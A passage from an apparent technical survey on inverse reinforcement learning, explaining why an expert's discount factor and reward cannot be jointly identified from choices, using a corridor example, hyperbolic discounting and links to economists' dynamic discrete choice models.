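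All these results require experts with identical rewards. A programmer can easily create two artificial agents that differ only in γ, but two people who differ in patience probably also want different things.

### When nobody knows the discount factor

The results so far also require the learner to know each expert's γ. Rawat and Rust cite work by Yao and colleagues as showing that experts with different planning horizons can identify both the reward and the discount factors. That result must depend on further conditions, because it doesn't hold in the corridor task. For example, the experts could have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, with a prize of 1.5 and a reward of 1 at the better door. Their values for going and turning would be the same if the discount factors were 0.45 and 0.25, the prize were 12 and the better door gave a reward of 2. The experts' choices therefore show that one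 discount factor is 1.8 times the other, but don't determine either one.

Economists have studied this problem for longer, using dynamic discrete choice models. These describe people who repeatedly choose from a short list of options, such as whether to replace a bus engine this month. Kang proves that the standard dynamic discrete choice model and maximum-entropy IRL, with matching settings, predict the same choices from the same reward and γ. They differ only in the explanation for why choices vary. Economists attribute the variation to influences the researcher can't see, while IRL researchers attribute it to a preference for randomness. Results about γ in one field therefore apply to the other.

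As Rawat and Rust explain, Rust, Magnac and Thesmar, and others showed that choices alone do not determine the reward, the discount factor γ and people's beliefs about what their actions lead to. Knowing the transition probabilities and fixing the reward of one anchor action in every state doesn't solve this, because there are still exactly as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities. Each γ then has its own reward that fits the data perfectly, so the data can't be used to test γ. Researchers therefore often assume a value for it.

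Abbring and Daljord showed that choices can identify γ if people's beliefs about the transitions are correct and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. For example, suppose a second corridor is one step longer than the first, and the learner knows that both end in the same prize and contain no other rewards. If the learner infers that the short corridor is worth 1.0935 to the expert and the long one 0.984, then γ is 0.984/1.0935, or about 0.9.

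But this estimate depends on the assumption that the prizes are equal. If the longer corridor's prize were 10% larger and the learner still treated the prizes as equal, it would infer a γ of 0.99, which gives the expert a planning horizon of 100 steps instead of 10.

Such errors matter for economic policy because economists use inferred preferences to predict what people would do under new rules. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's high tax on new cars. The tax had changed little, so the researchers had few past changes to learn from. Instead, they estimated car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under lower taxes. People pay for a car up front and use it for years, so the assumed γ affects the estimate of how much they value owning one.

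Rawat and Rust add that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data, as with the bricked-up corridor. A researcher may therefore be able to answer a particular question without knowing γ.

### People may not have a single discount factor

Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how fast people discount future rewards vary widely. This may be partly because a constant γ is the wrong model. A common alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. This weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

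Suppose a person in the corridor task discounts in this way with k = 0.2. Ten steps before reaching the start, the person values the immediate reward available there at 1/3 and the prize at 1.5/3.6, or 0.42, and so plans to go for the prize. At the start, the prize is worth 1.5/1.6, or 0.94, so the person takes the immediate reward of 1 instead. With a constant γ, the plan would never change as the person approached, because bringing both rewards closer by the same number of steps increases their values in the same proportion.

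A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 would infer a prize of about 1.29 from the choice at the start and 1.71 from the earlier plan, although the prize is 1.5 in both cases. If it knew the prize and estimated γ instead, it would get 0.86 from the choice and 0.94 from the plan. More data of either kind would make the learner more confident in the wrong number. Deciding whether the plan or the later choice shows what the person really wants requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

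Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem has a counterpart for hyperbolic discounting. Their proof relies on potential shaping, whose terms cancel because each step's weight is γ times the previous step's. With hyperbolic discounting, the ratio between successive weights isn't constant, so the same proof doesn't work.

### Mistaking a long plan for an immediate reward

Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic expert, one that cares only about immediate rewards. They are referring to maximum-entropy methods. If one reads their formula for a path's probability one step at a time, each action's probability seems to depend only on its immediate reward, as if every next state were equally valuable.

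This is too strong a description of the method by Ziebart and colleagues, which adds up the rewards along whole paths. When each action has only one possible outcome, that method treats the expert as not discounting. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it then matches a model of an expert that plans. In the corridor task, with the same rewards fixed as before, it would infer a prize of 1.09.

However, the remark is a fair warning about methods with very flexible rewards. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward can differ for every state, action and time step, such a method can fit the data perfectly by setting the reward to Q − V, the value of the expert's action minus the value of the state. That difference already includes everything the expert expects to receive later. Rawat and Rust make the same point about using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward, which always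 fits the observed behaviour but generally isn't the true reward.

In the corridor task, this method would assign an immediate reward about 0.09 higher to going than to taking, and no reward to the prize. Without the prize, the expert would take. A planner using the inferred reward would still go, because the method rewards going itself, which the expert chose only to reach the prize.

### Why planning less far ahead can still help

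Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu found that using a lower γ than the expert's can help a learner copy the expert's behaviour when demonstrations are scarce. This is compatible with the theorem by Skalse and Abate, because that theorem concerns the inferred reward, not behaviour. In the original corridor task, a learner with γ = 0.5 and a prize of 8.75 gives every choice the same value as the expert does, so it behaves the same way. The earlier theorem by Cao and colleagues implies that a learner can match the expert's behaviour with any γ, as long as the expert takes every action at least sometimes and the learner can choose any reward.

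The learner has to use the same γ to infer the reward and to plan, as Xu and colleagues did. If it inferred a prize of 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and then planned at γ = 0.5, it would take instead of going. It also has to allow rewards large enough to make up for the lower γ. With rewards capped at 5 and an assumed γ of 0.5, going would be worth at most 0.63, so no reward the learner could infer would account for the expert's choice to go.

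Someone who wants to know the expert's preferences can't choose γ for convenience in this way. If they are unsure of the expert's γ, they can repeat the inference over a plausible range. With the other rewards fixed as before, raising γ from 0.85 to 0.95 lowers the inferred prize from 1.78 to 1.28. The size of the prize remains uncertain, but at every γ in that range the expert would prefer the prize to the reward for taking if both came at the same time.
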